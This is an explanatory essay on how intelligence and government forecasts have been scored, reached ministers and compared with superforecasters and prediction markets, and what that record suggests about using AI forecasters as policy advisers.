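# What the record of government forecasting and foresight suggests about AI policy advisers

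## Forecasts, foresight and how they reach ministers

Government forecasting means judging how likely future events are, so that ministers can prepare for them or try to prevent them. Intelligence agencies do much of it. Their analysts judge whether a government will fall or an army will cross a border, and pass their judgement to people who can act on it. Many governments also have foresight units, small teams that study the longer term and usually don't attach probabilities to the futures they describe.

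The most accurate forecasts used to come from superforecasters, the people who did best in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. Hiring a team of them cost thousands of dollars and took weeks, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). An AI forecaster, which is a language model that usually has search tools and combines several runs into one probability, takes minutes. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, Alexander asked one for the chance that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and came with 212 sources. It put the chance at 7%, while a rival company's system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. AI forecasters are now about as accurate as skilled humans, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely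 reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

Many forecasters hold what fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* describes as a supply-side theory, that policymakers will take in accurate forecasts if someone publishes them. Some governments have already tested this theory, because they received accurate forecasts long before any machine could produce one. Their record is the best guide to what ministers will do with forecasts from AI.

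### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast states the probability that a defined event will happen by a set date, so that someone can score it later. Experts often prefer looser language. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), an account of a conference panel that June, Tetlock complained of phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Nobody can prove such a phrase wrong, which suits well-known experts because, if they give a number, they can at best tie with lesser-known rivals and may lose to them.

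Suppose two analysts estimate the chance that each of four governments will fall in the next year. In the past, about one in four governments of this kind has fallen within a year. This is the base rate, or how often events of a given kind happen. Analyst A uses the base rate and gives every government 25%. Analyst B studies each country and gives the four governments 80%, 30%, 20% and 10%. At the end of the year, the first government has fallen and the other three still stand.

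The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

| Country | Outcome | A's forecast | A's squared gap | B's forecast | B's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.80 | 0.0400 |
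| Second | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.30 | 0.0900 |
| Third | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.1875** | | **0.0450** |

A did better than someone who answered 50% every time, who would score 0.25. A is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A gave four events a 25% chance each, and one of them occurred. Yet A's forecasts would not help a minister with one crisis team decide where to send it abroad. They would help only with a budget, by suggesting how many such crises to expect.

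A lacks discrimination, the ability to separate events that happen from events that do not, which Tetlock called resolution on the Harvard panel. B discriminates well enough to outweigh a slight fault in calibration. B's probabilities average 35%, but only 25% of the governments fell. Four events are far too few to judge anyone by, and B may have been lucky. But a forecaster can be honest, well calibrated and of no help in choosing between cases, and a single Brier score does not show which quality is missing unless a statistician splits it into parts.

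Results for AI systems are now often reported on another scale, the "Brier Index". According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the Forecasting Research Institute began converting Brier scores to this index in March 2026. On it, 50% matches coin-flip guessing and 100% is perfect foresight. The conversion leaves the ranking of forecasters unchanged. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to events that all happened and a 31.1% chance to events that all failed to happen. That equals a Brier score of about 0.097. On the same scale, Analyst A scores roughly 57 and Analyst B roughly 79.

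None of these figures means much unless the reader knows which questions the forecasters answered. Harford notes that anyone can do well on whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month, but whether Vladimir Putin will be president at the end of 2030 is much harder to predict. Two scores are safely comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions.

### Futures without a score

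Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures, usually through scenarios and horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) describes a typical example, in which the Government Office for Science set out five plausible ways AI might develop so that departments could check their plans against each. The office did not say how likely any of them was, so nobody can give the scenarios a Brier score. They can be judged only by whether they led someone to make a more robust plan.

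Forecasts and foresight suit different decisions. A minister deciding this week whether to withdraw embassy staff needs a probability, but one designing a training system for the workers of 2045 cannot specify which event to forecast, and may find a handful of contrasting futures more useful. Disaster planning falls somewhere between. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, told the Harvard panel that emergency managers now assume the bad event will come and measure success by the harm they avoid. Managers working to that standard still want to know the odds, but they have a greater need to think through the disaster in advance.

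Harford thinks much of the value of scenario planning lies in the exercise, which brings experts and decision makers together to think systematically about things nobody can know. He compares an AI forecast to a student's essay written by a chatbot, which may be excellent even though the student has missed the thinking. If he is right, an AI system that produced five polished scenarios in a minute would supply the less valuable part of the exercise. The point also applies to some extent to forecasting, since Tetlock and his colleagues found that taking part in tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

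Scenarios can also lead to forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tying scenarios to observable triggers. For instance, if AI systems start completing multi-week software projects on their own, planners should revise the scenarios that assume slow progress. Once a planner has written down a trigger and a date, a forecaster can estimate the probability that the trigger will occur by then.

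### From analyst to minister

Analyst B's 80% still has to reach someone who can use it. Suppose B works in Britain at the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the Prime Minister, the National Security Council and senior officials. The organisation distinguishes analysis, which fits the available information together, from assessment, which describes the whole picture despite gaps in that information and explains why it matters to the reader. B has the most freedom at the start, when choosing the question, deciding which reports to trust and picking the wording. The wording will probably come from the official yardstick, which ties phrases such as "likely" to ranges of probability, so B may drop the 80% figure before anyone else sees it.

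The draft then goes to the Joint Intelligence Committee, where senior representatives from across government review and endorse assessments, aiming to give ministers an agreed text. Any member can question the evidence or press for softer wording, and the others have reason to take these requests seriously because they want agreement. The head of the Joint Intelligence Organisation also chairs the committee, so one official has authority over both the draft and the meeting that approves it.

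An assessment can be endorsed and still not reach a minister. According to an older official description of the Joint Intelligence Committee, members are to bring to their ministers, "as appropriate", the assessments that seem to call for action. This leaves the choice to each member, so an assessment can stop with that official even if nobody disagreed with it.

A forecast that does reach the minister competes with whatever the minister already believes. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026), a former British official, recalls more than once watching four men settle a policy overnight in Downing Street for announcement in the morning. She says other policies come from a minister or political adviser who is already sure, and nobody present has the standing or the incentive to object. In April 2022, she writes, the Ministry of Justice told prison staff to stop calling prisoners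 "residents", although research on the effects of such labels went back sixty years. Gilbert concedes that she can find no clean study showing that the word reduces reoffending, but she objects that the people deciding had presumably never looked. These are one insider's recollections in an essay that argues for new tools, and they cannot show how common such episodes are.

Outside national security, there may be no committee between a forecast and a decision, and the department that wants a policy may supply the forecast for it. Gilbert's example is a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service in England and Wales, which the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014 without a pilot. The ministry forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who did committed 22% more offences each. Ending the reform's contracts early cost a further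 £467 million. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive, so nobody could have checked the forecast in time to change course.

Policymakers can also ignore a forecast that reaches them intact. On 18 October 1990 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment, on Yugoslavia. The Office of the Historian's *The Breakup of Yugoslavia, 1990–1992* quotes its central judgement that the country would "cease to function as a federal state within a year" and probably dissolve within two. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence eight months later. Drafters and committees had not weakened the warning, but policymakers ignored it, according to Treverton and Miles's history of the episode, *Unheeded Warning of War: Why Policymakers Ignored the 1990 Yugoslavia Estimate* (2015).

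Even this blunt text would be awkward to score. Both claims have deadlines, but someone would have to define "cease to function", and the second uses "probably" where a scorer needs a number. The analysts also thought a full-scale war between the republics unlikely, and whether the fighting in Croatia in 1991 proved them wrong depends on what counts as full-scale.

They added that the United States and its allies could do little to hold Yugoslavia together. A reader who believed them therefore knew what to expect but had no guidance on how to respond. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that decision makers have generally underused forecasts partly because forecasts do not show how decisions affect outcomes. It recommends conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if some other event happens or some policy goes ahead.

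An agency head can also withdraw a judgement years after its readers have used it. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 finished reports. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them out of hundreds from the previous decade, and Ratcliffe said that they fell short of professional standards and of political independence. Anyone compiling a track record therefore has to decide whether to count withdrawn judgements.

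### Where AI can enter

AI can be used in this process as an analyst's tool, as the author of an assessment, or as a system that ministers query themselves. In each case, different people can change or drop a judgement.

Using AI as a tool for analysts changes least how advice reaches ministers. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, plans systems that will help to draft key judgements, edit for clarity and check drafts against the agency's standards. He promised that they would not do the analysts' thinking. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, also considers the technology well suited to filtering large datasets quickly. An AI forecaster could be used in the same way. Analyst B could buy a second opinion on each of the four governments for a few dollars and would still have to defend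 the final figure. In the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, James Ancell, who heads a foresight team in the Cabinet Office, describes a scenario he calls "Human Guardrails", in which analysts verify everything AI produces before a decision maker sees it. This safeguard depends on analysts having enough time to check, and they may be tempted to make only light edits when a draft already contains the key judgement.

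In April 2026, Ellis disclosed that the CIA had also used AI to generate an intelligence report, the first time it had done so. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written with no human involvement. An agency that works this way can keep its reviewers and its committee, but it loses the analyst who weighed the evidence and can answer for the wording when a committee member objects. Ellis expects officers to be managing teams of AI agents within a decade, which would make this way of working normal.

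When ministers put their own questions to a system, most of the steps between a forecast and the minister disappear. Ancell calls this "Self-Service" and warns his fellow analysts that they "might not always stand between the data and the decision-maker". The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in public. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government* reports that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet, and of the boards of federal bodies and government companies, from January 2026. An advisory seat gives the system a regular hearing but does not oblige anyone to act on its advice.

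A minister who asks an AI forecaster directly gets an answer that no committee has softened and no official has chosen whether to pass on. But the minister also loses colleagues who would notice a badly framed question, and can still ignore the answer. Alexander, who admires these systems, asked two of them how likely a US–China treaty to slow AI development was, with cryptographic checks on data centres. His own political movement was putting money and energy into such a treaty. The answers were 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at, and admitted that he had rejected them the first time they seriously challenged his view of the world. He may have been right about the question, but a minister could dismiss an unwelcome forecast about a favoured policy in the same way and be less open about it.

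Kayyem wants machine prediction to take her up to the point of decision, and human judgement and responsibility to take over from there. But a minister at that point will often want to know what would happen if the government did one thing rather than another, which calls for a conditional forecast. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The specialists he spoke to a year later expected gradual improvement and still rated the systems below top superforecasters.

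## How accurate intelligence assessments have been when scored

An AI forecaster is more useful to a minister whose analysts forecast badly. Few ministers know how well their analysts forecast, because most intelligence agencies never check their forecasts against events. The best evidence comes from a Canadian office that assigned a probability to each forecast and later recorded whether the event happened.

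### The Canadian archive

Alan Barnes directed the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic assessments for Canada's Privy Council Office and senior officials across government. He gave his analysts a fixed set of phrases for uncertainty and assigned each a probability, such as 90% for "almost certain" and 10% for "very unlikely". The numbers appeared only in internal versions of reports, and readers saw just the words. Barnes was already recording how events turned out when he met David Mandel, a behavioural scientist at Canada's defence research agency. Mandel offered to do the statistics, as he recalls in Policy Options.

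*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 3,881 judgements from reports that 15 analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. About a quarter explained past or current events, and 15% were conditional forecasts, which the study did not score. Of the remaining 2,315 forecasts, 1,943 had numerical probabilities. Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged whether each event had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both examined. After excluding unclear outcomes and a few other cases, the study had 1,514 forecasts to score.

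The mean Brier score was 0.074, whereas a forecaster who gave every event the base rate would have scored 0.240. Relative to that baseline, the analysts' discrimination lowered the score by 0.182 and their miscalibration raised it by 0.016. Their forecasts therefore accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes (0.182 out of 0.240). Analyst A, who gave every government the same 25%, would have accounted for none.

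In 94% of forecasts, excluding the few at exactly 50%, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that did not. Few forecasts were between 40% and 60%, so this record did not come from hedging. Given one event that happened and one that did not, a senior analyst would have given the higher probability to the event that happened about 95% of the time, and a junior analyst about 91%.

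The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. The gap was wider on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy, so readers got overly cautious probabilities where they most needed firm ones. Psychologists usually find that people are overconfident on hard questions. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts grow cautious because they must defend their judgements to managers and sceptical readers. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of analysts without that pressure, and difficulty and importance together explained only about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence.

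### Correcting the caution

If analysts are consistently too cautious, their agency can correct the forecasts before sending them out. Mandel and Barnes did this with a formula that pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1:

t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

Here f is the original forecast, t is the corrected one and a sets how far the correction moves forecasts away from 50%. When a is 1 nothing changes, and a forecast of 50% stays at 50% whatever the value of a. Mandel and Barnes tried values from 1 to 3 and found that 2.2 worked best. A forecast of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Raising 3 to the power of 2.2 gives odds of about 11 to 1, so the corrected forecast is about 92%.

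The correction cut the average miscalibration from 12.7% to 4.2%. A cruder version, which moved each forecast to another point on the division's own scale, cut it to 4.6%. It changed 60% to 75%, 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%, with matching changes below 50%.

These gains are probably a best case, because Mandel and Barnes chose the value of 2.2 using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement. The formula does not change discrimination, so even with miscalibration almost gone, the Brier score would fall only from 0.074 to about 0.060. The cruder version would also make an analyst who wrote "almost certain" appear certain.

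Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction. They also warn that some readers may have learned to treat their analysts' cautious forecasts as stronger than stated. Unless the agency told them about the change, those readers would correct the forecasts a second time.

### Were the questions easy?

One of the published examples gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Most people would have bet against that, and many such easy questions would make any forecaster look accurate. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested for this with a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, and could translate the wording of 2,013 into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident.

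The key judgements that open a report scored as well as the rest, though they should have scored worse if easy questions explained the result. Forecasts of 5% or less, or 95% or more, separated events from non-events less well than the forecasts in between, though they should have been the easiest. These results count against the idea that many near-certain forecasts raised the average, but they cannot show how well an informed outsider would have done. Testing that would require another forecaster to answer the same questions, such as the prediction market that researchers later compared with American intelligence reports.

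Mandel and Barnes's comparison with Tetlock's earlier research is weak for the same reason. The forecasts of Tetlock's best political experts accounted for only about 20% of the variation in outcomes, but those experts faced different questions from the intelligence analysts. In Policy Options, Mandel distrusts both people who would call the results a victory for the intelligence agencies and people who would explain them away.

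The other 1,609 forecasts, 44% of the larger set, used language too imprecise to score. Even when Mandel and Barnes gave all of them a probability of 50%, the whole set did much better than guesswork. But a reader would have learned little from the imprecise forecasts about how likely those events were.

Readers may also have lost accuracy on the forecasts with clearer wording. In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed about a decade of this Canadian research. They found high accuracy and underconfidence whether or not analysts had attached numbers, but a substantial loss of accuracy when readers supply their own meanings for the analysts' probability phrases. The score of 0.074 therefore applies to the numbers in the division's files, and ministers, who received only the words, may have come away with less accurate forecasts. Mandel and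 Irwin recommend giving readers the numbers.

### Scoring reports written in words

American reports came without numerical probabilities, so anyone scoring them first has to decide what the words meant. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) describes a way to do this. Most of the researchers worked at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that serves the US government. They applied the method to 14 documents: the declassified key judgements of two National Intelligence Estimates, on Iraq and on global terrorism, and 12 commercial forecasts from the firms Stratfor and Jane's.

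The researchers listed all 237 future events that the documents forecast without conditions, keeping the original wording. Several readers, most with years of experience in intelligence or policy, then set aside their own opinions and wrote down the probability that the documents implied for each event. The researchers averaged these figures. Separate raters, who had not seen the documents, judged whether each event had happened.

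The Iraq estimate described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish militant group's safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers put the implied probability that Turkey would succeed at 70%, 50% and 30%. One rater judged that Turkey had succeeded and another that it had not, so the forecast got no score. Overall, when two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time, and 187 events had a usable outcome.

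These documents were almost as well calibrated as the Canadian reports. The miscalibration part of their Brier score was 0.018, against 0.016 in Canada. They were much worse at distinguishing events that happened from events that did not, and their forecasts accounted for only 28% of the variation in outcomes. In the Iraq estimate, the average implied probability was 62% for events that happened and 58% for events that did not. The terrorism estimate did better, with averages of 79% and 54%. Each estimate had fewer than 40 scored events.

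Lehner and colleagues attribute the low discrimination to what analysts choose to write about. In short reports for busy officials, analysts skip the obvious and mostly describe what they expect to happen. As a result, 61% of the scored forecasts fell between 70% and 90%, and forecasts that close together cannot distinguish well between events that happen and events that don't. If that is right, published reports are a poor basis for measuring discrimination, and an agency that wants to measure it would also need to record the probabilities its analysts leave out.

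For 11 of the 14 documents, the readers might already have known the outcomes when they assigned probabilities, and been influenced by them. For the other three, they assigned probabilities before the outcomes were known. Calibration on those three was about the same and discrimination was better, so hindsight does not seem to have inflated the results.

The American documents tended to be overconfident, unlike the Canadian ones, which were underconfident. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010), an earlier analysis of ten of the American documents, found slight overconfidence. In the full set, readers put the forecast probability of 51 events at about 90%, and 41 of them (80%) happened. The Canadian formula would have raised those forecasts to about 99%, making them less accurate. This supports Mandel and Barnes's advice that each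 agency should study its own record first.

### Limits of the archives

About 20% of the numeric Canadian forecasts had ambiguous outcomes. When Mandel and Barnes counted these as partly right or unknown, the mean Brier score rose to 0.090. This is a mild test, because a forecast can miss an outcome coded as 0.5 by at most 0.5. If all 381 ambiguous forecasts had instead done no better than coin flips, the mean would be about 0.11, still less than half the score from always forecasting the base rate.

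It is harder to allow for analysts choosing their own questions, because an event that nobody thought to mention gets no score. The Canadian archive covers the Middle East up to the end of 2011, which includes the Arab Spring. The average over 1,514 forecasts doesn't show whether anyone in the division foresaw the uprisings, which is what a minister would ask first.

A forecast can also count as a miss because its warning succeeded, as when a government reads that a coup is likely and prevents it. Lehner and colleagues saw no hint of this effect in their data, and propose measuring it by comparing forecasts that influenced events with those that did not. This would require a record of what readers did. The public dataset of the Canadian forecasts, also called *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), lists the analyst's experience and each forecast's difficulty, importance,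 time frame, probability, outcome and score, but not whether a reader acted on it.

### Why few agencies keep score

Abbot Smith, who helped run the office that wrote America's national intelligence estimates, tried to work out how often they were right and found it impossible, as he describes in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*. He put the number of judgements to check at about 25,000, and many of them were hedged or conditional. A 2003 review led by Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of central intelligence, found that US intelligence had been right about three times in four. According to War on the Rocks, Kerr still concluded that usefulness to policymakers was a better test than counting correct calls.

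Analysts often told Lehner and colleagues that scoring was impossible or undesirable. Some argued that a useful warning has to come early, when the event still looks improbable. The researchers replied that an analyst who gives many events a 10% chance is well calibrated if about one in ten happens. Other analysts preferred critical reviews of individual reports, but these depend on memory. The political experts in Tetlock's research misremembered their own forecasts by 10 to 15 percentage points, toward what had happened.

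American agencies evaluate reports on their sourcing, objectivity and logic rather than their accuracy, according to Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (2014). Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that this system rewards analysts for volume and for pleasing their superiors, while those who question basic assumptions slow everyone down and get no credit if they turn out to be right. The system also hurt the agencies when Congress held critical hearings after the Arab Spring, because the agencies had no general record of accuracy to set against one conspicuous miss. Mandel and Barnes suspect that some agencies fear what a scorecard would show.

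In 2016, two serving British military intelligence officers, Hetherington and Dear, reported in *Assessing Assessments* that the armed forces had no means of checking how often their analysts' predictions came true. They quote a former officer who said that instructors graded trainees on delivery and plausibility, and rarely on accuracy. Vague wording makes accuracy harder to check. At the time, the official terrorism threat level was "severe", meaning that an attack was highly likely, but MI5 did not say over what period, and an attack is far more likely within a decade than on a single day.

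Official scales were meant to standardize the phrases analysts use for probability. But in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments says only a tiny percentage of them used the American scale.

No agency appears to have announced a scoring programme since 2021. In the closest recent work, *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide (2025) scored assessments that trainee analysts wrote during a qualification course in the Netherlands Armed Forces. Predictions in the more rigorous assessments were successful more often, which gives some support to agencies that grade assessments on method. The link between rigour and the precision of the trainees' probabilities was weaker than expected.

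Scoring forecasts also takes time that staff may not have, and Hetherington and Dear suggest giving the work to an outside body. Language models could probably now do much of it by extracting forecasts from old reports and searching for the outcomes. People would still have to settle cases like the Turkish one, in which two raters reached opposite verdicts on the same events.

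## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets run for intelligence agencies

The archives don't allow a comparison of analysts with outsiders, because the two groups never answered the same questions. In 2010 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began paying for such comparisons. It sponsored a forecasting tournament for members of the public and helped set up a prediction market for officials on a classified network.

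### The ACE tournament

The tournament was part of the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme, which ran until 2015. Five teams of researchers from universities and industry recruited volunteers, collected their forecasts and combined them into one probability per question. According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, the volunteers answered about 100 questions a year, and the teams sent their latest forecasts to an independent evaluator every day. The teams competed with one another and with a control group, whose forecast was a plain average of its members' answers. IARPA wanted a method that would beat the best existing forecasts by more than 50%.

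The intelligence agencies chose the questions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) mentions questions about the price of Brent crude oil, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. One question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012.

The evaluator calculated a Brier score for each day a question was open, then averaged over days and questions, so forecasters scored better if they were right early. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event happens. A team that says 50% for the first 60 days and 90% for the other 40 scores 0.25 on each early day and 0.01 on each late one, or 0.154 overall. A team that says 90% from the start gets a better score, 0.01.

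The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won easily. Over the first two years, its best method beat the control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%, according to Tetlock and colleagues. According to the case study, its final lead over the control group was more than 70%. On 86.2% of daily forecasts, the project gave a probability above 50% to events that happened or below 50% to events that did not. Canada's analysts reached 94% on this measure, but they had chosen their own questions.

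AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* translates the scores into something more familiar. A forecaster who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.16, which was about the middle of the field. One who says 93% and is right 93% of the time scores about 0.065, close to the best superforecasters and to the project's combined forecasts. (The project used an older version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so its scores are halved here to match the usual scale.)

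### What made the winners accurate

The project randomly assigned its volunteers to different ways of working so that researchers could measure the effect of each. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years. More than 2,200 people started the first year. All had a degree, and those who answered enough questions received $150 regardless of how well they did.

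Some volunteers took a 45-minute online course in probability that taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Trained forecasters scored about 10% better than untrained ones, and the benefit lasted the whole forecasting year. Over the project's four years, the gain from training ranged from 6% to 12%.

Other volunteers worked in online teams of up to 25, where they shared news and criticised one another's reasoning. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that working together, in teams or in prediction markets, added roughly another 10%. Some psychologists had expected the opposite, because people who forecast alone make independent mistakes that cancel out in the average. The project also tested people who worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts. They did better than those who could not and worse than the teams, so discussion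 seems to have helped beyond the benefit of seeing other forecasts.

After the first year, the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, 60 people, into five teams and called them superforecasters. Their scores did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as would have been expected if they had only been lucky. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts, also found that skill was consistent over time. Accurate forecasters tended to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

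The table gives average second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. A few questions had more than two possible outcomes, so halving the scores is only approximate.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
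| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the final week. This is probably the tournament's most valuable result for a minister who needs time to act. Much of the superforecasters' advantage came from giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't (discrimination), though they were also better calibrated than the ordinary teams.

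It is harder to say why the superforecasters were so good. The project kept no comparison group of top forecasters outside the elite teams, so we can't separate their talent from the effect of the teams and the flattering title. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. An agency that copied the selection method but gave its chosen analysts no time to update their forecasts would probably get a smaller gain.

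The largest measured gain, about 35% over a plain average, came from how the project combined its forecasts. Its best algorithm gave more weight to people with good records and to recent forecasts, then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. According to the case study, an average of 70% might become 90% if the forecasters behind it had been accurate before. This adjustment uses the same kind of formula that Mandel and Barnes applied to the Canadian forecasts, with *a* at about 2.6 in this example.

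Sharpening corrected the forecasts of overcautious analysts in Canada, but it can also help a crowd whose members are individually well calibrated. Suppose two people start from even odds and each learns a different fact that justifies a forecast of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Their average forecast is 70%, but someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or about 84%. Averaging understates what a group knows when its members have different evidence. When they all have the same evidence, it doesn't, and sharpening would make the group's forecast overconfident.

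The project also attributes about 10% of its lead over the other teams to better recruitment. The gains from recruitment, training, teamwork and the algorithm cannot simply be added, because each is measured against its own baseline.

### A market on the classified network

A prediction market trades contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 when North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date costs 60 cents, traders collectively think the chance is about 60%. The Intelligence Community Prediction Market worked like this, except that its traders used points instead of money, which avoided conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) says that IARPA and an office under the Director of National Intelligence launched it in 2010. It attracted an estimated 190,000 forecasts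 from 4,300 people, or about 44 each, before its funding ended in 2020.

Those averages don't show that only several hundred people traded often, according to Stastny and Lehner (2018) in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. Questions had detailed rules for deciding the outcome. Although the market was secret, its administrators often settled questions using BBC News, Reuters or the *Economist* website.

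A market needs frequent trading to keep its prices up to date, which is difficult on a network that few people are allowed to use. ACE's researchers also collected forecasts through prediction polls, in which people type in a probability. Polls are easier to use, and they were more accurate than markets once the ACE teams had developed good ways of weighting the answers.

### Did superforecasters beat the spies by 30%?

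On 1 November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that the tournament's top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts", even though the analysts could read intercepted communications. The claim spread widely, and the project's researchers later wrote that superforecasters had beaten American analysts by roughly 30%.

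The main evidence for it comes from Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues, who compared forecasts on 139 questions that ran on both the tournament and the classified market between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. Ignatius can hardly have relied on this result, because fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when he wrote. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, say they do not know what he saw.

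They also concede that the comparison did not test superforecasters separately. The winning method, "All Surveys Logit", weighted and sharpened forecasts from both ordinary volunteers and superforecasters. The following year, superforecasters trading in their own market did about as well as this method, but nobody has compared that market with the analysts' market. The data also include no comparison of individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

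*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb, looks at the other methods in Goldstein's comparison. When each group traded in its own prediction market, the project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Almost all of the 34.7% gap therefore appears only when the volunteers' forecasts are combined in the weighted and sharpened poll. Nobody ran the analysts' forecasts through the same algorithm, so we don't know exactly how much of the gap came from the averaging method, but it was probably a large share.

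Goldstein and colleagues also picked the winning method after seeing the results, which tends to make that method look better than it is. They replied that several of the project's other methods were within 2% of it, so the late choice probably matters less than the difference between a poll and a market.

Strikingly, volunteers with no access to secrets matched a market of people who had it, but this does not show that secrets are useless for forecasting. A commenter on Arb's review pointed out that intelligence analysts are specialists, so an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been guessing at the price of the rouble. The market's users chose their own questions, and nobody outside the agencies knows how many kept to their own subjects.

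### The market against intelligence reports

The comparison with volunteers did not cover the agencies' main product, the written report. Stastny and Lehner tested 41 reports that the agencies published between October 2012 and May 2014, each reflecting the agreed judgement of expert analysts from several agencies. They drew 99 forecasts from these reports, turned them into questions and posted them on the classified market.

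Five experienced analysts read reports they had not written and estimated the probabilities the reports implied, the method Lehner had used on declassified estimates. Each analyst also made a personal forecast before reading a report and revised it afterwards. The researchers compared the analysts' estimates with the market price on the same day.

The market was more accurate, with probabilities that were on average 0.302 away from the outcome, compared with 0.416 for the probabilities readers inferred from the reports. Traders had newer information, because at least 13 days passed between a report's publication and its questions appearing on the market. But the market's lead was largest after the shortest delays and almost vanished when the delay exceeded 50 days, the opposite of what we would expect if newer information explained it. When the readers adjusted the reports' implied probabilities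 for later events, their average error fell only to 0.394.

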